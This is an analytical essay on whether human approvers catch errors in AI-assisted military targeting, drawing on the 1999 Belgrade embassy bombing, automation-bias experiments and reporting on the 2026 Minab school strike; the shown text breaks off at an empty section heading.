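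If the two radars really are independent, the force is treating the truck's position as less certain than it is, and may hold back from a strike it could have made safely. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) includes a numerical example in which the bound from covariance intersection is very conservative. Similarly, an approver who treats any second report as a copy of the first will never be misled by repetition, but she will sometimes refuse to strike a real launcher that two independent sources found.

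### When the reviewer misses what the software missed

Human review has its own version of this arithmetic. Suppose a force wrongly suspects 1,000 objects that it should leave alone. Its software, screening all of them, would fail to clear 100. A reviewer who went through all 1,000 by herself would also fail to clear 100. If their misses are independent, only 10 objects get past both, or 1 per cent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share that gets past both is

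0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055.

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation. The force would now attack 55 of the objects, more than five times as many as before.

In practice the reviewer sees only the 100 objects that the software failed to clear. She stops 90 of them if her misses are independent of the software's, but only 45 if they are correlated at 0.5. In a test on a random sample of the original 1,000, she would catch 90 per cent in either case, so her score would be a poor guide to what her approval adds.

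A weaker reviewer could do better if his mistakes were independent of the software's. If he missed 30 per cent of errors, he would let through 30 objects, whereas the stronger reviewer, whose mistakes are correlated with the software's, lets through 55. This is a reason to ask somebody who knows the town, even if he knows little about launchers.

Keeping the reviewer away from the software's data would reduce the correlation but wouldn't always remove it, because some objects are hard for everybody. Say that 900 of the 1,000 objects are easy, and the software and the reviewer each miss 5 per cent of those, while 100 are hard and each misses 55 per cent. Each still misses 100 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both will miss about 32 of the same objects, roughly three times the 10 expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. A tanker under a tarpaulin looks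 like a launcher in two separate photographs. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a report of where the vehicle filled up.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 embassy staff. The United States said it had meant to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away.

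Two officials gave the fullest American explanation. Pickering (1999), an under secretary of state, presented it to the Chinese government in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*. Tenet (1999), the director of the CIA, gave a committee of Congress much the same account in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*.

By their account, the CIA had a street address for the agency, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but no coordinates. An intelligence officer looked at three maps, none of which marked the agency or showed the embassy where it now stood. The officer then worked out the position from house numbers on parallel streets about a mile away. This method led to the embassy because the numbering didn't run the same way on all the streets, as the officer had assumed it did.

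Staff then checked the location against databases of places that forces must not strike. All the databases that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at its old address, about four miles away, although it had moved in 1996. According to Pickering, the target and no-hit databases "were not independently constructed", so the old address had spread from one to another. Somebody who consulted all of them would have learned no more about the embassy's location than they had from the first.

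European Command, the US headquarters for the region, ran its own database review, comparing the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database. Tenet called this a "circular process". A match could rule out a typing error but could not establish which building stood there.

A check has to be informative as well as independent. The satellite images came from a different source, but they didn't help either. Analysts saw no flags or seals and took this as a sign that the building wasn't an embassy. But an embassy without a visible flag looks like an office block from above, so the images would have looked much the same in both cases and should barely have changed the odds.

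Additional reviewers didn't find the error either. Reviewers considered the nomination at three CIA meetings without discussing how the officer had located the building. The package contained no warning about the method, so reviewers elsewhere assumed that the location was right. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, who testified alongside Tenet, said that the approval process normally covered the target's military value and the danger to people nearby, but not the coordinates. Staff took that danger seriously enough to schedule the attack for midnight, so that a sports facility next to the building would be empty. Pickering added that everyone had confidence in the procedure because many past locations had been correct.

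The two officials' accounts differ on whether Washington reviewed the target package. Pickering told the Chinese that a Pentagon review had found nothing different from the review in Europe, while Hamre told Congress that the review that should have happened in Washington never did. Whether it happened probably made no difference, since another review of the same package would have started from the same target location.

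The information that could have stopped the strike was easy to get. The embassy's address was in the phone book, on the diplomatic list and in a 1997 intelligence report. Some CIA employees knew the building, but nobody asked them because nobody was looking for the embassy.

One intelligence officer, who had no role in the targeting, did challenge the location. He heard of the nomination by chance and remembered that the agency's headquarters was a block away. He called the task force in Naples on 4 May and that evening found information supporting his memory, but he left for training before passing it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the strike was that night. By the time he reached someone in Naples, the bomber was on its way, and the officers there say they took him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target belonging to the agency.

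The officer's doubt met every condition for an independent check. It came from his own memory of other information, he hadn't helped to prepare the package, and he gained nothing from its approval. But no procedure gave him a way to halt the strike. Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the committee, said that even if the officer had succeeded, this would not have shown that the system worked.

China never accepted this explanation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) calls it impossible that the United States didn't know where the embassy was, and argues that American target databases were frequently updated and clearly separated targets from protected sites. The American account comes from the government that dropped the bombs, which had strong reason to present the attack as an accident. But it is also a detailed admission of failure by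 several agencies, and a reader who distrusts the government's motive can still learn from the description of the checks, because none of them could have found the mistake.

The case doesn't show how often ordinary checks failed in that war. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999) reported that this was the only target the CIA picked in the 11-week campaign, so the nomination took an unusual route. The case also involved no AI. Fusion software could have helped if it had connected the phone book to the map, but if it had merged only the existing databases, it would have shown several sources agreeing on the wrong address.

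### What provenance can reveal

Hamre's main remedy was to require more provenance, the record of where information came from, when, and through which steps. He said that future target folders would have to include how analysts had located the target and how confident they were. He told the committee that the Pentagon would not have used that folder as the basis for a strike if it had known the method. He had the benefit of hindsight, but his claim is plausible because the method was plainly unsuitable for aiming bombs at a particular building in a city.

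Provenance is most useful for finding copies. Suppose three entries in the record for building 212 describe it as a command post: an intercepted message from last year, an ally's target list and an analyst's assessment. If the software has kept the history of each entry, an approver can see that the ally took its entry from the intercept and that the analyst cited both, so all three rest on one message that is a year old. An approver with twenty seconds won't have time to trace this herself, so the software would have to count the separate origins for her and show the date of the oldest evidence.

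A complete record of this kind is difficult to keep, even in networks of machines, where Forsling and colleagues describe tracking common information as generally cumbersome and sometimes impossible. People make it harder, because an officer who reads a report and mentions it in a briefing a week later has produced what looks like a new source. One partial remedy in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* is for stations to exchange what is new in each measurement instead of their full conclusions. A brigade following this advice would pass on "drone image, 09.10, heavy vehicle with a long cylinder" and leave out "launcher, 90 per cent", so that the next headquarters could see whether it already had the image.

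Even perfect provenance can show that an entry came from a named informant on a certain date, but not whether he was telling the truth. It may also miss that two sources share an origin. Two informants with separate records may both be repeating a rumour from the same café, and two vision models from different companies may have learned from the same public images. Provenance also describes only the information in the system, so it can't reveal that nobody ever added the clinic. And it helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. In 1999, a folder with the note "location estimated from parallel streets" would have changed nothing if every reviewer had skipped that line.

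### Can a force afford independence?

Commanders have a serious objection to requiring fully independent checks, which could take too long. Each one needs another sensor or informant, other software, and a reviewer who answers to somebody else. Arranging that could take hours, while a launcher may drive away in minutes or fire on the force's own troops. Even at ten minutes per check, 1,000 nominations would take about 167 hours of staff time. A rule that nobody can follow might also do harm, because officers under pressure would record a glance at the same screen as an independent check.

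The objection is strongest in dynamic targeting and much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years. Officials had been considering the procurement agency as a target since March 1999, and the bomber took off in May. At the hearing, Dixon distinguished between a pilot who errs in a split second under fire and a staff that errs over weeks of planning. A force can do most of its independent checking of fixed targets before a war, but it must then keep the results up to date. Tenet said that database work was widely regarded as "unrewarding, and unappreciated", and that it was often the first activity to be cut.

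For the rest, a force can choose where to use its few independent checks. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations from desert and villages, 40 of the 49 mistakes were among the 100 nominations from villages. If staff have time to check 100 nominations and pick them at random, those 100 will include about five mistakes. If they check the 100 from villages instead, those will include 40. With a check that catches nine mistakes in ten, they would prevent 36 wrong strikes rather than four or five, for the same 17 hours of work.

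This depends on knowing where the risk is, and the estimate of risk mustn't come from the picture that staff are checking. In the controller that Lowrance and colleagues proposed, it partly does. The Belgrade target would have looked safe on any measure that relied on the databases, since they showed no protected sites nearby. Hamre suggested a better criterion, which was to take extra care over office buildings in cities and less care over oil refineries, because few other things look like a refinery. Staff can apply that rule without trusting any database. They should also check some apparently safe nominations at random, since otherwise they will miss any kind of mistake that nobody expected.

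A force can also measure how independent its checks are. Graf stresses that this requires paired data, meaning the errors of both sources on the same cases. Knowing each source's general weaknesses isn't enough, because two sensors can be weak in the same way and still err on different occasions. For human review, a force would collect cases where the truth later became clear and count how often the software and the reviewer were both wrong. If each missed 10 per cent of 200 known errors, about two joint misses would suggest independence and about 11 would suggest a correlation of 0.5. With 20 known errors, the expected numbers would be 0.2 and 1.1, which are too close to tell apart. A blind second review, in which the second person doesn't see the first verdict, is one way to collect such pairs.

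A similar test works for position estimates. If the software reports a variance of 50 square metres but the squared errors average 100, the reported variance is too low. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* advises engineers to treat a persistent gap like this as a sign that they have overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a fault in their noise model. The comparison requires true positions from outside the system, or at least measurements that don't share its errors.

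Some strikes will still rest on a single source. A commander whose troops are under fire from a tree line may have one drone image and no time to gather more evidence, and she may be right to attack. Her staff can record that there was only one image, so that the next headquarters doesn't count her strike report as a second sighting.

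## Do people correct the system when it is wrong?

An approver may have time, an independent source and the power to refuse, and still accept a wrong nomination because the software proposed it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a water tanker that the software labelled a launcher. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, such as when the software doesn't mark a clinic and the approver never looks for one. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

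### Random advice about drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to play a drone operator for 12 rounds. Each round showed eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant could keep or change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

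The robot disagreed at random in half of the rounds, so its opinion was worthless. In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants changed their answer in 58 per cent of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67 per cent. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72 per cent for first answers to 54 per cent in the laboratory, and from 65 to 41 per cent online. The online group's final accuracy was below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

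The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants changed their answers in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box. This similarity makes the result more relevant to software that draws boxes on a map.

The participants were not simply being foolish. Suppose a person is right with probability p and her adviser with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a choice between two options, the odds that the adviser is right are

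q × (1 − p) to p × (1 − q),

which is better than even whenever q is larger than p. She should therefore side with whichever of them is right more often. People in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, so changing their answers made sense given what they believed. Their mistake was to believe it, since they had no evidence of the robot's ability and it had told them it could be wrong. An approver who has never seen figures for her system's precision is in much the same position.

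The robot's agreement also misled people. Participants who kept their answer after it agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the robot agreed and disagreed at random. An analyst who glances at a photograph, thinks it shows a launcher and then reads a label saying the same could become too confident in the same way.

The participants did show some judgement. They were less likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, and less likely to change their minds after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies. Those who kept their answers had also been more confident in them initially.

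Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants could not zoom in, call for a second drone or ask a colleague. The experiment is most informative about approvers who have almost nothing to check the system's answer against except their own fading impression.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave people more information. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to use a set of defined features to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. The survey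 described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Advice of this kind contradicts the first answer about half the time, so if hardly anyone abandoned an answer the adviser had confirmed, people switched to the adviser's answer in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements. That is less often than in the drone experiments, even though most participants could barely do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

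People's chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice also varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. But their measure includes changes from wrong to right, so a high rate isn't necessarily a sign of bias. The groups also differed by only four to nine percentage points.

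This task is closer to checking a label in a targeting cell, because participants could compare an object with a description. However, they committed to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first and may never form her own opinion.

### Cockpits in the 1990s

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed, the students who had it responded far less often than those who relied on the instruments alone. The aid had apparently led them to stop reading instruments that would have shown them what was wrong.

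Experience did not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional airline pilots through simulated flights where both kinds of error were possible. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" warning signs that had never appeared. If approvers do the same, an investigator can't rely on an officer's honest recollection that the image confirmed the target.

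Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested whether a second person helps. When the automation failed to report problems, two-person crews missed as many as people working alone, and they followed its wrong instructions just as often. A second approver who looks at the same screen as the first may therefore not reduce these errors.

These aids were simple by current standards, and the error rates of 1990s students don't show how often an officer would miss a mistake by Maven. The lasting contributions of this work are the distinction between the two kinds of error and the finding that people can overlook accurate information in front of them because a machine is also monitoring the situation.

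### Cadets and serving personnel

Recent experiments with military participants have found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the aircraft task. It compares them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer from the visible features, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

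The cadets also started out more sceptical. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were the larger group by 7 points.

This is encouraging for armed forces, but the reason for the gap is unclear. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right and civilians 52 per cent, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove this difference. The civilians also answered three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including courses on AI, made the cadets better judges of advice, though they say they can't prove it. In their statistical model, a background in AI did not predict who would resist wrong advice.

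The scoring also appears to miscount mistakes that participants shared with the AI. A participant counted as following the AI only if she changed her answer to match it. If she and the AI both took an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, she had nothing to change, and the scoring apparently recorded this as a correct rejection of bad advice. The number of rounds analysed suggests this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it can hardly have left out those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. This is a serious gap for targeting, because an approver's review cannot catch a mistake she shares with the software.

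The same scoring inflates the figure for algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure seems to include every trial in which a participant was already right and kept her answer.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers on a task closer to combat. The trainees controlled a remote gun protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person approached or walked past, carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. The trainees had orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of real object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

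The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. The trainees seem to have relied on what they could see for themselves, which was good evidence in this experiment. Dobos and colleagues had also warned them that labels could be inaccurate. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

The trainees ignored the labels, but their own judgement was unreliable. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model (a standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome), they imply that in the sharper version of the first set of clips, trainees chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person held a rifle. When the person held a camera, they chose correctly only about 29 per cent of the time, firing in roughly seven cases out of ten. Correct labels brought no measurable improvement. In the second set of clips,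 the trainees chose correctly about 95 per cent of the time in the sharper footage, so the labels could have improved their accuracy only slightly.

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the system. The gap was widest when many civilians might die. The researchers found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky objects that legal scholars often assume it without evidence.

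He has a point, because this study's participants and interface resemble real targeting more than those in any of the other experiments. But comparing approval rates by source measures which source people trust more, and approvers can distrust software without catching its mistakes. If they accepted 95 per cent of nominations from human analysts and 90 per cent of those from software, they would show algorithm aversion and still approve nearly everything. To find out whether people correct the system, researchers would need to compare approval rates for its correct and incorrect nominations. Shereshevsky himself cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

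People may also distrust machines more on moral questions than on factual ones. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical dilemmas in military decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none of those advised by the robot said they followed it blindly. But few people would say that of themselves, and Mosier's pilots show how unreliable such accounts can be. A targeting system also usually presents its output as a factual report, such as that a vehicle is a launcher, rather than as moral advice, and the approver may accept the report as fact before any moral question arises.

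### When rejecting the machine is the mistake

Whether algorithm aversion protects civilians depends on whether the software is nominating targets or warning of civilians. An approver who distrusts nominations will refuse more strikes, including some on lawful targets that later fire on her own side. If she distrusts warnings, she may approve strikes on people the software correctly identified as civilians.

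Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and trusted their own wrong judgement. Training people to doubt software in general could therefore make some mistakes more likely, so they need to know which outputs to doubt.

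An experiment from outside the military helps to explain why people find it hard to correct a system. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested professional radiologists reading X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. A person can therefore underrate a machine in general and still be too reassured when it agrees with them. Access to the patient's clinical history did improve diagnoses, because it contained facts that the AI had not used. For a person approving a strike, the equivalent would be a report from somebody who has been inside building 212.

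*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both the human and the AI when the human alone was better than the AI, perhaps because such people could tell when the AI was wrong. When the AI alone was better, adding a human tended to make the results worse.

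The average result in these experiments is evidence against the common assumption that a person and a machine will catch each other's mistakes just because they work together. It doesn't show that a force should remove the human whenever the software scores better on tests, because the experiments mostly scored answers as right or wrong, and a wrongful strike may matter more than a missed target.

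### Time, workload and confidence

Critics of fast targeting usually blame haste for poor review. In the nine-country survey, harder rounds raised the rate at which people changed their answers after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. Those rounds could combine a shorter time limit with more thoroughly hidden features, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of time. The reduction in the time limit, from 10 seconds to 7, is also small compared with the difference between a minute per target and an hour.

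People can defer to a system even without time pressure. In the drone experiments, participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but they still deferred in most disagreements because the image no longer contained the symbol they needed. The Australian trainees had only about 20 seconds, but they could see the person in front of the gun. More time therefore helps an approver mainly when she has relevant evidence to examine.

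Workload probably matters as well, since checking takes effort that people can avoid by accepting a ready-made answer. The experiments with cadets provide little evidence about this because they were short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees made 12 decisions each. An officer who has been reviewing nominations for hours may behave quite differently than she did on her tenth target.

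Descriptions of a system's reliability also affect how people respond to its advice. Cadets at West Point changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey said the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training". Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, because the cadets responded to evidence of quality and cared little whether the adviser was human or artificial. In this experiment, however, the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets were right to care about testing, but they had to rely on the survey's description of it. A contractor that overstated how thoroughly it had tested a model could mislead the more conscientious officers most.

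### Explanations

An explanation could help an approver judge a nomination or merely persuade her to accept it. In the Israeli study, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap between their trust in the system and in human officers. According to the abstract, such features also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Whether that improves targeting depends on which strikes people became more willing to approve. The explanations corrected an unjustified distrust if the extra approvals went to lawful targets, but only made the software more convincing if they went equally to right and wrong nominations.

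Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they get people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, "identified as a launcher because of its long cylindrical load" may sound informative even though it would fit a water tanker equally well. An approver would gain more from the original image, its date and a list of what the system had not checked.

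As another remedy, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's answer, or showing the answer only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in the drone experiments answered before the robot did, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. Answering first may help, but people also need evidence that would justify keeping their answer.

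### Training and accountability

Training has had mixed results. People whom Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught about automation bias made fewer errors of commission (following wrong advice) but just as many errors of omission (missing problems the system didn't flag). This makes sense, because people who have been warned to be suspicious of advice can check it when it appears, but they still don't know where to look when the system gives none.

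Expertise in the task may matter more than knowledge of AI. A person who knows what a launcher looks like can recognise a wrong label without understanding neural networks. The West Point cadets' better performance and their ability to identify aircraft fit this explanation, but no experiment here randomly assigned people to training in either recognition or AI and compared the results.

Officials often answer concerns about automation by pointing out that commanders remain responsible. In Mosier's experiment, requiring pilots to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors, but this comparison was made after the event, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. The study gives little support to the idea that telling an approver she is responsible will make her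 check.

Holding officers responsible could even encourage them to defer to the system. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which a person relies on a machine partly to reduce her guilt if something goes wrong. An officer who rejects a nomination and lets a launcher escape has to defend her own judgement, while one who accepts it can say she followed an approved system. Accountability encourages officers to check nominations only if superiors will also blame them for accepting bad ones too readily.

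### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments put participants under a real chain of command. A student lost nothing by disagreeing with the robot, but an officer who keeps refusing targets may slow down an operation, annoy her commander and damage her career. Kahn and colleagues note that a force could also order its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Even an officer free of automation bias would then make mistakes, because she would be following orders.

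The participants knew that no one would die, even the Israeli personnel, whose study came closest to actual practice. This could distort the results in either direction. Fear of killing civilians might make a real approver more careful than a volunteer, while anger at the enemy or danger to her own troops might make her less careful.

Most of the advice in these experiments was also much less accurate than a force would tolerate. In the drone and aircraft tasks, half of it was wrong. If a system's precision were 99 per cent, an approver would have an 89 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes in 12 nominations, so researchers use high error rates to have something to measure. But people may become less alert as they get used to good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate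 than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 correct nominations in a row may therefore be easier to mislead than a student who has just started using the system.

The advisers in the drone and aircraft tasks gave a brief verdict in a text box. A language model can argue for a target in several fluent paragraphs and answer objections, so the rate at which people deferred in those tasks doesn't show how an approver would respond to a language model.

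The largest gap in the evidence concerns errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system did not report it. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these errors because participants in the aircraft task could correct themselves only after receiving advice. The cockpit experiments did measure them, but the pilot could see the missing information on another instrument. To test this for building 212, researchers would have to leave the clinic off every screen in the room, give approvers a telephone number they could call to learn about it, and count how many called.

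## What do known strikes show about who decided?

On 28 February 2026, an American missile strike destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The military's targeting database still listed the site as military, although a US analyst had noticed the change years earlier and recorded it in a different system.

Outsiders mostly hear about strikes that go wrong. Bad target nominations that an approver refused rarely become public, so the known cases can't show how often review works. The force that carried out the strike also holds the records, and Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that it is difficult to establish a decision-support system's role in a particular attack without privileged access. But a well-documented case can show where somebody could have stopped the strike and what they would have needed to know.

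### A school on a former naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that satellite images from 2013 show one compound, and that by 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base. Images from 2018 show bright paint, a football pitch and playground markings, according to The Free Press Journal's account of a Bloomberg investigation that cited more than two dozen current and former US officials. Most of what is known about the American side comes from unnamed officials like these, because the Pentagon has not published its own findings.

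In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital tool that had no link to the main targeting database, and the database continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

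A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*). Accounts differ slightly on what they thought it was. Bloomberg's sources describe an IRGC facility, while the Washington Post's sources, according to Newser, said somebody had categorised the building as a factory, possibly confusing it with a nearby arms depot.

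The New York Times reported that targeting staff relied on satellite pictures about seven years old, which did not show the school. But commercial images already showed the football pitch by early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the military's pictures were somewhat older than reported, or they did show signs of a school and nobody recognised them. A careful reviewer might have caught the mistake if the pictures showed the pitch, but could not have seen it if they were older.

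Counts of the dead vary. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 people by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, the Associated Press reports. Airwars' count has the best support because it rests on names that others can check. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The Associated Press cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168, but CNN cites them for 168 children and 14 adults, which would make 182. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites Iranian authorities for a toll of at least 175. A group of US senators used the same figure in a July letter, released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), and wrote that the strike would, if the reports were true, be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

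### The alerts that commanders set aside

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a July 2026 CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had issued alerts about old targeting information that needed to be verified again. Senior commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly, and two of CNN's three sources described the reason as "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. "It was obviously old info", one source said. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until last.

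Updating the mobile targets first was a reasonable way to use scarce analysts, because a launcher may move within the day. But a building's occupants can change, and its coordinates will still look valid.

The alerts are important evidence about who decided. An approver who saw only the entry for this building could not have learned about the school from it. But a commander who knew the entry was ten years old could have asked for a new satellite image or left the site off the first day's list. If CNN's sources are right, somebody had the authority to take either step and chose not to.

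That person probably wasn't thinking about this building. If most of the fixed sites had old records, most may have carried the same alert, and an alert on hundreds of entries doesn't help anyone find the one that is wrong. In that case, the commanders had to choose between attacking fixed sites in bulk on old information and attacking fewer of them. This was a human decision about hundreds of targets at once, and it left little for whoever approved the individual strikes to decide. The evidence for it comes from three unnamed sources. A White House official told CNN only that the inquiry was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

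Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening attack had left much less time than usual to prepare targets. However, the United States chose when the war began. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, said that "a rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing" as an emergency in which troops respond to an attack.

Staff had other opportunities to catch the error. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether anyone at US Central Command (CENTCOM) started it for the Iranian targets. Reviewers would also normally check each target again in the last day or two before a strike. The missiles were Tomahawks,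 which have no crew. An aircrew overhead might have noticed children in the yard, since it was a school day and the morning was clear.

### What staff expected Maven to catch

Some CENTCOM personnel trusted the Maven Smart System too much, according to Bloomberg's sources, and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Maven gave no such warning about the school. According to Zee News, there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack the building. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was responsible for the strike. People familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality, but added that users can come to expect more of a system than the company has contracted to provide.

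Such an expectation can do harm even when the software works exactly as specified, because everyone may assume that someone else is doing a check that nobody does. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of old records are wrong about what a site is now, and that staff believe the software flags nine in ten of the wrong ones. Among 1,000 unflagged targets, they would expect about five to have wrong records. If the software doesn't check for this, the number would be about 50.

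This account, in which staff waited for a warning, and CNN's, in which commanders ignored warnings, can both be true if the alerts concerned only the age of a record, while staff expected Maven to flag disagreements between sources. The analyst's 2019 note contradicted the database, but software can compare the two only if it receives both. The public accounts do not establish whether the tool that held the note was among Maven's data sources. If it was, Maven had the decisive fact but did not flag it; otherwise, the fact was lost before fusion began.

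After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it isn't an admission of fault, because a company can add a feature that nobody had ordered before. The change may also strengthen the habit that investigators criticised, since staff will now have some reason to be reassured when the software flags no problem. How reassured they should be depends on the share of bad records it catches, and no public source gives a figure.

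### People at fault, or AI?

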